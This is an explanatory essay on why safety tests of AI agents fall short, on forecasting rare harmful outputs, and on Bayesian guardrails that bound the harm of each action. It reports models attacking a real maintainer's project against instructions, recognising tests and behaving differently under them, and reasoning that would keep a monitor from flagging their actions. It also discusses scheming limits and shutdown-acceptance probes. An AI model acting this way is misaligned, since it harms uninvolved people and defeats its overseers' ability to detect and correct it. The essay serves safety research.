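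Nobody can reliably count the runs in which a model recognises a test, because it may do so without writing it down. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test on its own in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named an alignment test in 45% of answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true share could be anywhere between 2% and 45%.

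GPT-5.5's clean record has a different weakness. When the model held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, so it might attack in an environment with fewer obstacles.

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated can also behave worse than it would in use, because it expects no one to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high an estimate for real exercises. But its attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if everything was simulated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that it continued to take such actions, though less often, when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

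Models can also mistake reality for a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as a simulated character. OpenAI found that a model expressed similar beliefs in 0.76% of its real internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

Asking a model what it would do can't replace observing what it does. The researchers replayed the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

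This is a problem for monitors that read a model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with poor arguments. For example, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. In a similar incident during Anthropic's own tests, the reasoning that led the model to act would probably also have kept the company's monitor from raising an alarm, because it made the model's actions look acceptable.

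Some safety arguments for agents nevertheless contain numerical limits. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example for an agent that writes code at a fictional company. The probability of harm without human malice must stay below 1 in 20,000, and half of that is allotted to *scheming*, in which the agent secretly works against its operators. If the limit of 1 in 40,000 for scheming applied to each task, showing with 95% confidence that the agent meets it would take about 120,000 test tasks without harm. But a scheming agent has a reason to behave well when it suspects a test, so even this result would be weak evidence that it meets the limit in actual use.

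### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

When scale is the only problem, developers can learn more from a test than the number of failures. Jones and colleagues use a request's *elicitation probability*, the probability p that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behaviour. For a fixed harmful answer, developers can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. Otherwise, they can estimate p by sampling many answers to the same request. A model will almost certainly pass an ordinary test on a request with p = 0.01%, but it is far more likely to produce the harmful behaviour on that request than on one with p = 10⁻¹².

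The method converts each p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. For many distributions, the far end of this curve approaches a straight line,

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the most dangerous of n requests, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives

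ψ = −(ln n + b) / a.

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in n divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving in this way, one request in 10,000 reaches 10⁻², and one in 100,000 reaches 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 requests would probably show no failures, but extrapolating from its elicitation probabilities would give the worst of 100,000 requests a one-in-ten chance of eliciting one.

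Jones and colleagues tested this on instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000.

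The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large errors probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. A valid 95% upper bound would be too low at most 5% of the time.

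The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers gave a model up to 90,000 job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept being temporarily shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

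Jones and colleagues expect their forecasting method to extend to billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 requests to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the range of their longest tests. The method also assumes that requests in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. If a model recognises when it is being tested, its elicitation probabilities may differ between testing and use. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, so that developers can update the forecast as use changes and see how close the model is to a first failure.

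### A bound on the harm of each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing each action before the agent takes it, rather than estimating how often the agent fails. A *guardrail*, a component that can block actions, computes an upper bound on the probability that the proposed action causes harm and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold C.

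The calculation starts from a list of *theories*, each of which gives a probability for every possible observation and for harm after every possible action. Each theory τ has a prior probability P(τ). After observing data D, Bayes' rule gives its posterior probability. If the observations are independent under each theory, this is proportional to

P(τ) · Π P_τ(z), multiplied over all observations z in D.

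Theories that predicted the data well gain probability and the others lose it.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder of old files and, with invented numbers, three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the files | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| A monthly report uses some of them | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 |
| They are the only copy of customer records | 1% | 60% | 0.0060 |

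Adding up the products gives an average harm probability of 1.1%. A guardrail that compared this average with a 2% threshold would allow the deletion. But if the customer records are in the folder, the true probability of harm is 60%.

For independent observations from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues instead use the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. This is the *cautious but plausible* theory, here the one about customer records. Write τ* for the true theory and τ̃ for the cautious one. Once there are enough data,

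P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D),

where x is the action and its context. The guardrail therefore uses 60% as its bound and rejects the deletion.

The proof uses the fact that, with enough independent data, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior. The cautious theory's posterior times its harm probability is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Since the cautious theory's posterior can't be higher, its harm probability must be at least as high. The theorem guarantees that a finite amount of data is enough but doesn't give the amount, so the developers can't tell when the inequality starts to hold.

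An agent's observations are not independent, since they depend on its earlier actions. The true theory may then never have the highest posterior, but its posterior is unlikely to fall very far. Because the true theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior does not rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The true theory's posterior therefore has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ · P(τ*), where P(τ*) is its prior.

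This leads to two bounds. The simpler one is the largest product in the table divided by δ · P(τ*). With δ = 5% and a prior of 10% for the true theory, it equals 0.006/0.005 = 1.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The better bound uses a set of credible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ · P(τ*), the true theory is in this set at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and then

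P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ max P(harm | x, τ, D), over all theories τ in the set.

In the example, the guarantee holds only if α is below 0.005. All three theories are then in the set, the bound is 60%, and the guardrail rejects the deletion. With α = 0.05, the customer-records theory is excluded and the bound falls to 5%. With α = 0.2, only the most plausible theory remains, the bound is 0.1%, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

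### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determine how much each arm pays on average, so there are 1,024 equally likely theories. The machine explodes and ends the game if a single payout exceeds a limit, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns each.

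With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. For intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that uses the average harm probability, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold in this game, was about as cautious as the one with a low α.

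For 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. In practice the bound held more often than the theorem requires, but for large α this was mostly because of fairly safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated that probability.

Even a guardrail that knew the true theory let the agent die often when the threshold was 10%. If every action has a 10% chance of harm, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is

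1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%.

The threshold would have to be about 0.04% per action to keep the risk for a whole game below 1%. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would need a far lower threshold.

### What has to be true

The true theory must be on the list and have a prior above zero. The researchers can list every possible theory for a slot machine, but nobody can do so for an agent on the internet, because each theory would have to describe people, software and organisations. If the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth, which may predict the data well but be wrong about harm.

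A longer list is more likely to contain the true theory, but it also makes the guardrail more cautious. Ten more hidden values would turn the 1,024 theories into about a million. Each theory's prior would be a thousandth of what it was, and α would have to shrink by the same factor. More theories would then stay in the set, including far-fetched ones, and a single theory that predicts disaster is enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems.

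The guardrail also has to compute the posteriors and search for the cautious theories before every action. It can't do this exactly for a realistic list of theories, so the researchers expect to train neural networks to approximate the calculation. The theorems don't cover the approximation errors, and an agent could learn to propose actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

Finally, someone has to specify harm and supply data about it. The proposal leaves this to future work, apart from suggesting that the theories can include different readings of a safety rule written in ordinary language. The data also can't distinguish "harm occurred" from "the system recorded harm" until the recording fails. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set. If the true theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

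### Work since 2025

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the proposal into a guardrail called Scientist AI, which estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule. The guardrail would also reject questions whose premise is extremely improbable, because probabilities conditioned on such a premise are unreliable.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* whether the network that estimates these probabilities could itself be dangerous, for example by understating risks to steer events. They would train it to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training data would record most texts as "someone claimed this" instead of as facts, and training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The guardrail withholds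 an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. For example, an answer that increases the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log-odds by about 0.69.

The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are to begin with. They should be rare because a harmful plan would require many coordinated underestimates, and nothing in training directly favors these. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or misuse of an honest predictor. It also limits only the harm estimated under the posterior, which may differ from the true, unknown harm. For the step that turns texts into labelled claims, the paper only lists requirements.

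### Two kinds of assumption

The Bayesian bound would solve problems that a test-set bound can't. It holds for every action at every moment at once, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing the request. The theories describe whole sequences of observations, so they can account for changes in how the model is used. The bound also limits the harm of an action regardless of which agent proposes it, so it doesn't depend on how that agent behaved in tests. Proofs show that no method can give a useful guarantee for every single input without further assumptions. The Bayesian bound is consistent with these proofs because its list of theories and their priors are such assumptions.

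Those assumptions are demanding for a narrow task with a stable population of inputs, where a test set can be used instead. The developers of the stop-sign recogniser can rely on 1,497 representative images without a miss rather than a theory of how streets produce images. Nobody has yet computed the Bayesian bound for anything close to a real agent, and the 2024 paper tested it only on the slot machine.

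Developers of an approximate guardrail could measure its reliability by counting how many of the actions it accepts turn out to be harmful. But to turn that count into a bound on its error rate in use, they would again need a representative sample of the actions agents will propose.
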